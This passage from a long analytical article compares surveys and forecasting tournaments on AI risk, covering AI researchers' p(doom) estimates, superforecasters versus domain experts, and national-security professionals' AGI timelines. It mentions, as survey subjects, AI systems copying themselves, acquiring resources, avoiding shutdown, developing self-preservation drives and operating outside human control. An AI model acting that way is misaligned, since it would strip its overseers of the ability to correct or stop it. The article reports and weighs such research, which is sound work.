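| Alignment and control | 4.0% | "high-stakes decisions using AI without knowing that is aligned with our interests" |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
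| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI." |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% | "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" |

These shares add up to 12%, which is the maximum because some answers may appear in more than one row. The minimum is 4%, if every one of these answers carried three of the five codes. The true figure is probably closer to 12%, because all the shares in the London list add up to about 137%, so the average answer had only about 1.4 codes. Not all of these answers express fear of superintelligence. The first example in the table could be about a system that a bank uses today, and the third hardly expresses a worry at all.

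These answers might have topped the list instead of coming sixteenth if they had been merged into one category. O'Donovan and colleagues elsewhere combine malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use into a cluster with nearly 25% of answers. That cluster would still be about twice as large as a merged cluster for advanced AI, so their main conclusion, that researchers worry more about how people use AI than about AI escaping control, still holds. But the gap between 25% and 12% is much smaller than the one between 25% and 3%.

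Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories and that a larger group than the 3% expressed worries about the control or alignment of future AI. The team does not report testing how often two people would code the same answer the same way. Such a test matters most for small categories, where moving 40 answers changes the result by a percentage point.

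The 7.6% response rate also overstates participation, because it counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of the 99,516 people invited, 5.3% completed it, compared with 14% for the Expert Survey. The London team kept 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. It did not pay respondents, and it reports no comparison of respondents with non-respondents. The bias could run in either direction. A questionnaire about responsibility and public engagement may appeal to researchers who already think about the social effects of AI, just as one about the future of AI may appeal to those who think about superintelligence.

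The two samples also differ. The London team defined AI researchers very broadly, and a quarter of its respondents said their job did not mostly involve AI. The Expert Survey invited people who had published at selective venues. If researchers nearer the centre of the field are more concerned, the broader sample would lower the London figure, but neither survey shows by how much.

### Why both figures can be true

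Even two flawless surveys of the same people could have produced these results, because the 5% is the median respondent's probability estimate and the 3% is a share of people. The 3% is more comparable to the 38% to 51% of respondents who gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, which makes the gap look even wider.

Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of the Expert Survey's respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% saying that it deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the London survey, only 8.8% named misinformation as their main worry. This doesn't mean that nine in ten AI researchers are relaxed about misinformation, because every worry looks rare when each person can name only one.

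A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals ranked seventh of the eleven scenarios, but more than 30% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about each of the eleven. Going from over 30% to 3.4% is a drop by a factor of almost nine or more, similar to the drop for misinformation. The Expert Survey's respondents therefore ranked their worries much as the London respondents did, with misinformation near the top and runaway AI further down.

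That ranking is unsurprising. Respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9%. If more than 18% of them had put it at 50% or higher, the mean would have exceeded 9% even if everyone else had said zero. So at least 82% thought it less likely than not, and most of them can name something more probable when asked for a single worry.

The two teams disagree more about interpretation than about data. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. Yet 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. It is hard to call a technology normal if it will inevitably match human intelligence, though the survey didn't define AGI and some respondents may have had a modest version of it in mind.

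Grace and colleagues write that concern about existential risk is widespread in the AI research community. In their survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. But 55% also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. After reading Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

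### Differences inside the field

Researchers also disagree in ways the overall median doesn't show, and where they work explains little of the disagreement. In the Expert Survey, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both academia and industry. It was 10% among respondents who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America. It was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. An appendix table shows a larger gap between these last two groups, with 71% of those who had thought a lot and 34% of those who had thought little putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the 38% for the whole sample, so the medians are safer to use.

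Other teams have found somewhat less concern. Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey in which 524 authors from two of the same conferences gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 survey, 36% of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

Field suggests that the disagreement comes from two opposing views of AI. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to believe that humans could always switch it off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. People who saw AI as a tool usually knew less about AI safety. Of the respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that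 "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests, based on figures like these, that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. The share of respondents who had at most heard of a term was a third for the alignment problem, 58% for scalable oversight and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. But 43% had also at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic principle of their own subject, machine learning. Not recognising a term is weak evidence that someone has never considered the idea. For example, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the thesis of instrumental convergence, although most of the sample barely knew that term.

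Field's comparisons between professions are even less reliable, because the groups seem to be very small. All nine averages he reports for safety researchers match multiples of one seventh to two decimal places, which suggests that they come from only seven people. The averages for industry are consistent with a group of fourteen.

Researchers also disagree about whether current methods can lead to AGI. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing approaches to machine learning could produce it. When an AAAI panel asked 475 respondents a similar question, 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would be enough, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. In the same survey, 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI. The scaling question was about only one route to AGI, though sceptics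 sometimes cite such results as evidence that the field doesn't take superintelligence seriously. A researcher can doubt that larger versions of today's models will reach AGI and still expect a new method to succeed, which may explain why half of the London sample called AGI inevitable.

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes interviews with 25 AI researchers at leading companies and universities about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more capable successor, which designs a better one in turn. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe risks from AI. That is a much higher proportion than for any category in the London survey, but the interviewees could name several risks and knew the topic of the interview.

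The larger surveys suggest that the idea is respectable but far from universally accepted. In 2023 the median respondent to the Expert Survey gave about even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The London list has no category for automated research, and the nearest one, the speed of AI development, has 1.6% of answers. Perhaps few researchers were thinking about automated research in mid-2024, or the coders put it in another category.

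People who work on AI safety full time are the most worried group. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting of AI safety leaders polled attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times the median that published AI researchers gave for the next 100 years. Almost three quarters thought that AGI, defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was at least as likely as not to arrive by 2035.

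This sample is clearly selected. People become leaders in AI safety because they think the danger is large, and the organisers of such a meeting invite people who share that concern. The 25% shows what committed specialists believe, so quoting it as the opinion of AI researchers would be a mistake. Adding 59 of these specialists to the Expert Survey's sample would hardly change its median, because they would make up only about 2% of the total.

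### Support for slowing down

In 2023, the Expert Survey asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. The answers come closer than these probabilities to showing what researchers want done. Of the respondents, 39% chose faster progress, 27% chose the current speed and 35% chose slower progress, including only 5% who chose "much slower". Researchers, whose median p(doom) was 5%, were thus split fairly evenly between slower and faster progress.

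In November 2026, Sandle reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This would be a marked change from 2023 if the two surveys reached similar people, but the questions differed. Frontier development is narrower than AI progress as a whole, and a researcher who works on medical imaging can support limits on a handful of companies without restricting her own work. The 2023 question was also about the pace that would make people hopeful, while the newer result concerns what they favour. Without knowing whom the pollsters invited and how many refused, nobody can separate a change of opinion from a change of sample.

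The Expert Survey had already recorded unease outside the small group of safety campaigners in 2016. The median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, and almost half wanted safety research to have higher priority. The growing support for restraint may well be new, but the wider unease was there years before Sandle wrote that it was no longer confined to campaigners.

### The certainty trough

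O'Donovan and colleagues offer an explanation for the contrast between the public debate and their results. It comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued that certainty about a technology depends on a person's distance from it. Those who build it know its flaws and the guesswork behind it, so they are unsure. People one step away, such as managers and committed users, see the finished product and trust the claims made for it. Opponents and outsiders are doubtful again. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough because uncertainty, plotted against distance, dips in the middle. His original case was the accuracy of nuclear missiles.

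If "distance lends enchantment" holds for AI, executives, investors and commentators would make confident predictions of paradise or extinction while researchers hesitate. The London team says that its results support this hypothesis and that the people closest to the technology are more uncertain. Tech Brew had already quoted the team making the same claim in April 2025.

The London data can't establish this, because they show that researchers worry about many different things but not how sure each researcher is. The team also had no comparable group one step removed from the technology. It did compare sectors, and found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Whether that fits the theory depends on the work those researchers do. A researcher in a firm may be building the most advanced models, which would put her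 at the centre, or applying someone else's model to insurance claims, which would put her in the trough.

The Expert Survey offers better evidence for half of the theory, that many individual researchers are unsure whether the result will be good or bad. Each respondent divided 100% probability among five outcomes, and in 2023, 64% gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad result. The theory also requires people one step removed from the research to be surer than the researchers, but the survey didn't include any of those people.

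The safety leaders are the nearest thing to such a group, if one accepts the common criticism that they theorise about AI more than they build it. Their answers don't fit the theory. On a yes-or-no question, a person who says 50% is as uncertain as possible, and one who says 5% is fairly confident that the event won't happen, so the safety leaders, with a median of 25%, were less certain than the conference authors. Field's seven safety researchers fit the theory better. On whether humans can always switch off a misbehaving AI, they averaged 1.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 2.9, close to the neutral midpoint. But answers to that question varied widely, so the academics' average could reflect firm opinions on both sides rather than uncertainty.

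Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, the best-known examples of certainty, are both computer scientists rather than people at one remove from the research, and their estimates lie at opposite extremes. A proper test of the certainty trough would involve asking the same question of people who train frontier models, people who sell or invest in them, and people who do neither. Each person would give a range of probabilities as well as a best guess.

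## A tournament that put the same questions to experts in several fields

Unlike the surveys of AI researchers, which didn't include biologists or nuclear analysts, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament can show to some extent whether AI researchers are more worried than other experts. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had 169 people estimate the dangers of AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change and debate their answers. Participants forecast the main risks both within and outside their own fields.

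### How it worked

Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate predictions. Most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The rest did well on a public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open. Their records come from questions that resolve within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinction.

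To find experts, the institute contacted university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people volunteered. Analysts judged them by their publications and work history, and the institute chose 32 experts on AI, about a dozen each on biological and nuclear risk, nine on climate, and 15 on long-run threats to humanity in general. In the tournament, a "domain expert" is a specialist in the risk being forecast, so a nuclear analyst is a domain expert on nuclear war but not on AI.

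Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of either superforecasters or experts, with experts from different fields on the same team. The organisers next merged expert teams with superforecaster teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. The published medians come from the end of this process, by which point nuclear and biology experts had been able to discuss AI with AI experts.

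Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that writing the definitions took about six months. The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Neither definition covers a future in which billions of people live under the control of machines, but some of the questions put to conference authors did. The same person could therefore give a lower number in the tournament than in the survey where the median was 5%.

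The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. The institute also gave prizes for well-argued explanations. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that people with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates. The five AI experts in the top fifth of scores gave a median estimate of 0.24% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, below even the superforecasters' median.

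Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. They are a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may have already known each other's opinions. Nobody has shown that a high score is a sign of good judgment about the distant future, so the superforecasters' higher scores don't yet count against the worried experts.

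### AI extinction, seen from inside and outside the field

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. AI experts rated extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

But superforecasters are generalists, so comparing AI experts with them shows little about how AI experts differ from specialists in other subjects. Mandel (2023) reports in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* that experts on other risks put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. The AI experts' estimate was only one and a half times as high, while the superforecasters' was about a fifth as high. Most of the gap was therefore between the superforecasters and both groups of experts.

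The table sets these estimates beside the institute's results for nuclear weapons. All are medians for events by 2100.

| Group | AI extinction | Nuclear extinction | Nuclear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in that risk | 3% | 0.55% | 8% |
| Experts in other fields | 2% | 0.19% | 8% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Members of the public | 2% | 2% | 10% |

The 2% may be a little too high as an estimate of what biology, nuclear and climate specialists thought. Mandel counts 48 experts on risks other than AI, including 15 who study existential risk in general. If the median includes those 15, they gave almost a third of the answers and may have raised it.

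The public put the chance of AI extinction at 2% and gave the same figure for nuclear extinction, as the last row of the table shows. Mandel cites the AI figure to argue that experts and the public agree that AI is the greatest threat, but the equal nuclear figure undermines that argument. The public also put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2030 at 1%, a thousand times the superforecasters' figure. As with the conference authors, asking for percentages may have inflated the answers. The public's median for extinction from all causes was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 30 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very rare events.

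The medians don't show how much people disagreed, even among forecasters used to small probabilities. The highest superforecaster estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The middle half of the AI experts' answers spanned more percentage points than any other group's. Only 29 AI experts answered, so the difference between 3% and 2% could easily be due to chance.

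### Do specialists rate their own danger higher?

If the difference is real, it could be because AI experts know more about the risk or because people who already feared AI chose to study it. The other fields offer a way to compare these explanations, because both could also apply to experts such as nuclear analysts.

If specialists in every field rate the danger they study higher than other experts do, AI experts are behaving like other specialists. That pattern would also suggest self-selection, with people who already worry about a danger choosing to study it, because learning about a danger should sometimes be reassuring. Someone who studies asteroids, for example, may learn that deadly impacts are rarer than she thought. If knowledge were the only influence, specialists should give higher estimates than other experts in some fields and lower estimates in others. A gap in AI alone would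 be harder to interpret. It could mean that AI has dangers only specialists see, or that AI attracts worried people in a way other subjects don't.

The nuclear results support the idea of a general pattern for extinction but not for catastrophe. Nuclear experts rated nuclear extinction about three times as likely as experts in other fields did, a proportionally larger gap than the one for AI. Both groups put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, so the nuclear experts thought such a catastrophe more likely to kill everyone. For earlier dates, the nuclear experts gave slightly lower estimates than the others, at 1% against 1.4% for 2030 and 3.4% against 4% for 2050.

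That is probably because of nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The institute suggests this as a reason experts and superforecasters differed more about extinction than about catastrophe, and it could also explain the gap between experts. Specialists may know the climate models better, but one team noted that most research on nuclear winter seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control. The team found it hard to tell whether the frightening models had led researchers to campaign or campaigners had produced the frightening models, a difficulty that AI safety research also raises.

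General existential-risk experts put the risk of nuclear extinction at 0.7%, higher than any other expert group, including nuclear specialists. Only 14 of them answered, but the result fits poorly with the view that alarm depends on detailed knowledge of the technology. It fits better with the idea that people who devote themselves to existential risk think it more likely.

The AI experts were not gloomy about everything. The median forecast for nuclear extinction in the table's other-fields row was 0.19%, and AI experts must have supplied about half or more of that row's 44 answers, since the biology and climate experts together numbered only about 21.

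The tournament produced less evidence on biology than it could have, because the organisers left questions about catastrophic pathogens out of the main event and asked them only once, in a survey afterwards. The institute's funders were worried that discussing these pathogens might spread dangerous information. Hadshar reports that superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.8% from engineered pathogens and 1% from natural ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander, who had compiled the 2015 list of worried AI researchers, reports that experts gave 8% and superforecasters 4% on a question about natural plagues, which apparently covered a less deadly event. Specialists were again more pessimistic than generalists, but this doesn't show whether biologists fear plagues more than AI or nuclear experts do. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological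 Risk* (2023) nonetheless treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for biological catastrophe, though it notes that the two groups disagreed substantially.

Experts and superforecasters did agree about natural threats such as asteroids and solar flares, putting the chance that they cause extinction by 2100 at about 0.004%. Karger had wondered whether experts would exaggerate every small probability, and took this agreement as evidence that they don't. Both groups could start from the same long records of such events. No comparable records exist for AI, which leaves more room for temperament and prior belief to affect the forecasts.

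The comparisons give no evidence that AI experts' risk estimates exceed other experts' by more than is usual for specialists. But they can't rule it out, because the nuclear comparison includes only 13 specialists.

### Who volunteered

The gap between AI experts and the other experts may be small partly because of who chose to enter a tournament about human extinction. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Many of the biologists and nuclear analysts therefore probably shared friends, reading and assumptions with the AI experts.

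If the experts belonged to the same community, their answers would be more alike. A biologist picked at random from a university might have put the chance of human extinction from AI far below 2%, and the gap between AI experts and ordinary scientists would then be much larger than in the tournament. The AI experts may also have been more worried than their own colleagues. The organisers acknowledged that their volunteers could not represent the experts in each field.

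Alexander had almost the opposite worry. He suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction, perhaps including some of the AI experts, who might have worked on robot arms. He quoted Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more concerned about AI than most, who "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". McCluskey met only a small fraction of the participants, and the organisers say the sample included well-published researchers from leading laboratories. Still, a sample of 32 could include both committed safety researchers and people who had never thought much about the subject, and a single median would not show how their forecasts differed.

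### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers had hoped that experts and superforecasters would learn from each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, despite rewards for sharing good arguments.

Some of the problems were practical. McCluskey complained that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He wanted to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Other participants said they were tired by the time the two sides met. Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%).

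Karger and colleagues think the better explanation is that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. The participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were about long-range AI risk. This plausibly explains the worried participants' forecasts, but sceptics could also dismiss a distant danger with little risk of being corrected soon.

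The two sides disagreed more about what powerful AI would do than about whether it was coming. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. Hadshar reports that a survey after the tournament asked participants to assume AGI by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure. Their economic forecasts differed even more. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

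The superforecasters treated AI as a priority despite their low estimate of 0.38%. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only after the tournament, when asked how to divide $50 billion if the world were spending nothing on any of the risks.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

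In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller follow-up on AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 who weren't spent eight weeks reading, debating in writing and talking on video calls. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

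At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4's release, not to anything the sceptics had told them.

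The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so a lack of effort or understanding is a poor explanation this time for why the sceptics were not alarmed. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed strongly with each other, and people with settled opinions are harder to persuade than the average researcher. Because participants were selected for their views, the 11-to-11 split doesn't show how common either view is.

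The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was that METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought this had about a 1% chance of happening, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would be reassured if years passed without such a finding. Participants expected that learning whether it had happened would narrow the gap between the groups' estimates by only about one percentage point.

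The two groups agreed much more about the long run. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass human thinking in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and widespread misery. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

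The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived. Neither position depends on technical knowledge of AI, which may be why exchanging information had so little effect. Participants also said they would be strongly influenced if their peers changed their minds, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that a person's social circle can be an important predictor of their beliefs about AI risk. People may have good reason to follow colleagues whose judgment they trust, but 20 worried experts who rely on each other provide less evidence than 20 who reached the same view separately.

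### Checking the short-range forecasts

Some of the tournament's near-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions, including four about AI. Three are about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The fourth is about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

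| What AI achieved | Probability experts had given it | Probability superforecasters had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, the experts had assigned a 25% chance to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters 10%. This is some evidence that specialists knew more about how quickly AI was improving. It also weakens one reason for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates of the danger, since their general skill at prediction did not extend to AI.

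Overall, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters within their own fields, but their greater optimism about climate technology made their forecasts there less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. That could reflect knowledge, or a habit of expecting fast progress in their own subject that happened to be right.

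The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Someone can correctly predict that AI will pass a mathematics exam without having any special insight into whether it will kill people. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

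### The continuing panel

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the institute's newer work better reflects current opinion. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025 and will question AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters for three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the most recent results, based on answers from April and May of that year.

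The superforecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than the experts do, whereas in the 2022 tournament they expected it 14 years later than the experts did. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. The panel defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job. The superforecasters and the experts both gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and if it does, the superforecasters expect it in 2047 and the experts in 2050. The definitions and the people have changed since 2022, so the dates don't show how far anyone's views moved.

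These are forecasts of when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 might answer 2045 because they think the panel will take five years to agree. Such forecasts are easy to mistake for direct predictions about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an error over that kind of wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel also placed AI on a ten-point scale of historical importance, on which electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average estimate rose by 0.2 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, but only 0.07 for the public.

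The two groups now take AI's power about equally seriously, though this doesn't mean they fear it. Among the experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of the superforecasters and 42% of the public. The report's main findings concern timing and impact rather than extinction, so we can't tell from them whether the eightfold gap of 2022 has closed.

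They also treat the experts as one group, which hides any difference between the computer scientists and the economists on the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and several universities compared economists and AI experts directly, questioning 69 leading economists and 52 AI experts from industry and policy between October 2025 and February 2026. But that study was about AI's economic effects, and an economist who expects modest growth from AI may still worry about losing control of it.

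## What other professions and the public say

The tournament's 48 experts on risks other than AI had volunteered to spend months forecasting human extinction, so their answers are a poor guide to what most biologists or diplomats think. Several surveys reached other professions in 2026, but most were about AI tools or AI policy. The survey with the most direct questions about superintelligence mainly reached people who already worked on AI.

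### National security professionals

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran that survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of the 111 people who completed the survey had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. The respondents included retired generals, intelligence leaders and former senior directors of the National Security Council. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2015 open letter, supported the project. Two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

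The think tank sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, followed up participants' suggestions, and offered $150 for a questionnaire that took 30 to 50 minutes. About 32% of those invited took part, twice the Expert Survey's response rate. But 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. According to the report's limitations section, the sample may over-represent people who see AI as an important policy issue. The foreword suggests that a sample of over 100 keeps the results from leaning too far in either direction, but sample size can't do that if the think tank's contacts are unusually interested in AI.

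Respondents gave dates for "AGI-like" systems, which have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems, which significantly surpass humans in all domains. They also estimated several risks.

| What respondents estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Year in which AGI-like systems emerge | Median 2032 |
| Year in which AGI becomes superintelligence | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
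| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most respondents said below 1% |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say these early dates are close to the predictions of professional forecasters, but the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, who answered that same spring, expected AGI in 2050 if it comes this century. The definitions differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 18-year gap.

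The security professionals' extinction estimates, by contrast, are low. Most put extinction below 1%, while published AI researchers gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a median probability of 5% over the next 100 years. Part of the gap comes from the questions. The security survey covered only 50 years, left out disempowerment, and had people choose from ranges, including one below 1%, which makes very small answers easier to give. But the security professionals also gave lower odds of catastrophe. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's web summary, 40% of them gave it at least a 5% chance, so the median answer was below 5%. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 12% chance to an event about eighty times as deadly, though over a longer period, ending in 2100.

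A one-in-three chance of losing control seems hard to reconcile with a chance of extinction below 1%. Some respondents may have pictured a single AI agent evading its operators for a week. The web summary describes an irreversible loss of control, and if respondents read the question that way, many of them must think humanity would survive it.

People changed the meaning of the 33% figure as they repeated it. At least half of the respondents thought there was no more than about a one-in-three chance that AI would escape control within ten years. The web summary reported instead that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape control. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that this would happen within ten years (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

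The survey's best-known result concerns the highest risk of catastrophe that respondents thought society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% put the limit below 1%, 26% put it at 5% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared each person's limit with that person's estimate of the risk, and found that 61% rated the risk at or above their limit.

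Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61% is 34 people, less than a third of the full sample. Nine of the 34 picked the same range for both answers, so some of them may think the risk is slightly below their limit. The other 25 clearly thought the risk too high, while the remaining 22 of the 56 clearly thought it acceptable. The foreword says a majority of respondents put the risk at or above their limit, but that is true only of those willing to name both numbers. Still, many of these people, who have had long careers in government, think their country is running a risk of mass death that it shouldn't accept.

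Their everyday priorities resemble those of AI researchers. When they ranked threats to national security, 72% put deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three and 51% included automated disinformation. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI came joint third, with 39%. A few respondents rejected the whole subject, and one wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy".

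The survey also offers slight evidence for the certainty trough, the idea that people one step removed from a technology are surer about it than its makers. Of the respondents who answered questions on biological weapons, 33% said that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of their development and 37% said that it will within two or three years. Melissa Hopkins, who advises on emerging technology at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said at the launch event that she finds less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. This is only one adviser's impression, but it has a plausible explanation. One respondent argued that designing a pathogen matters less than being able to grow, store and spread it, and people who have worked in a laboratory know how hard those steps are.

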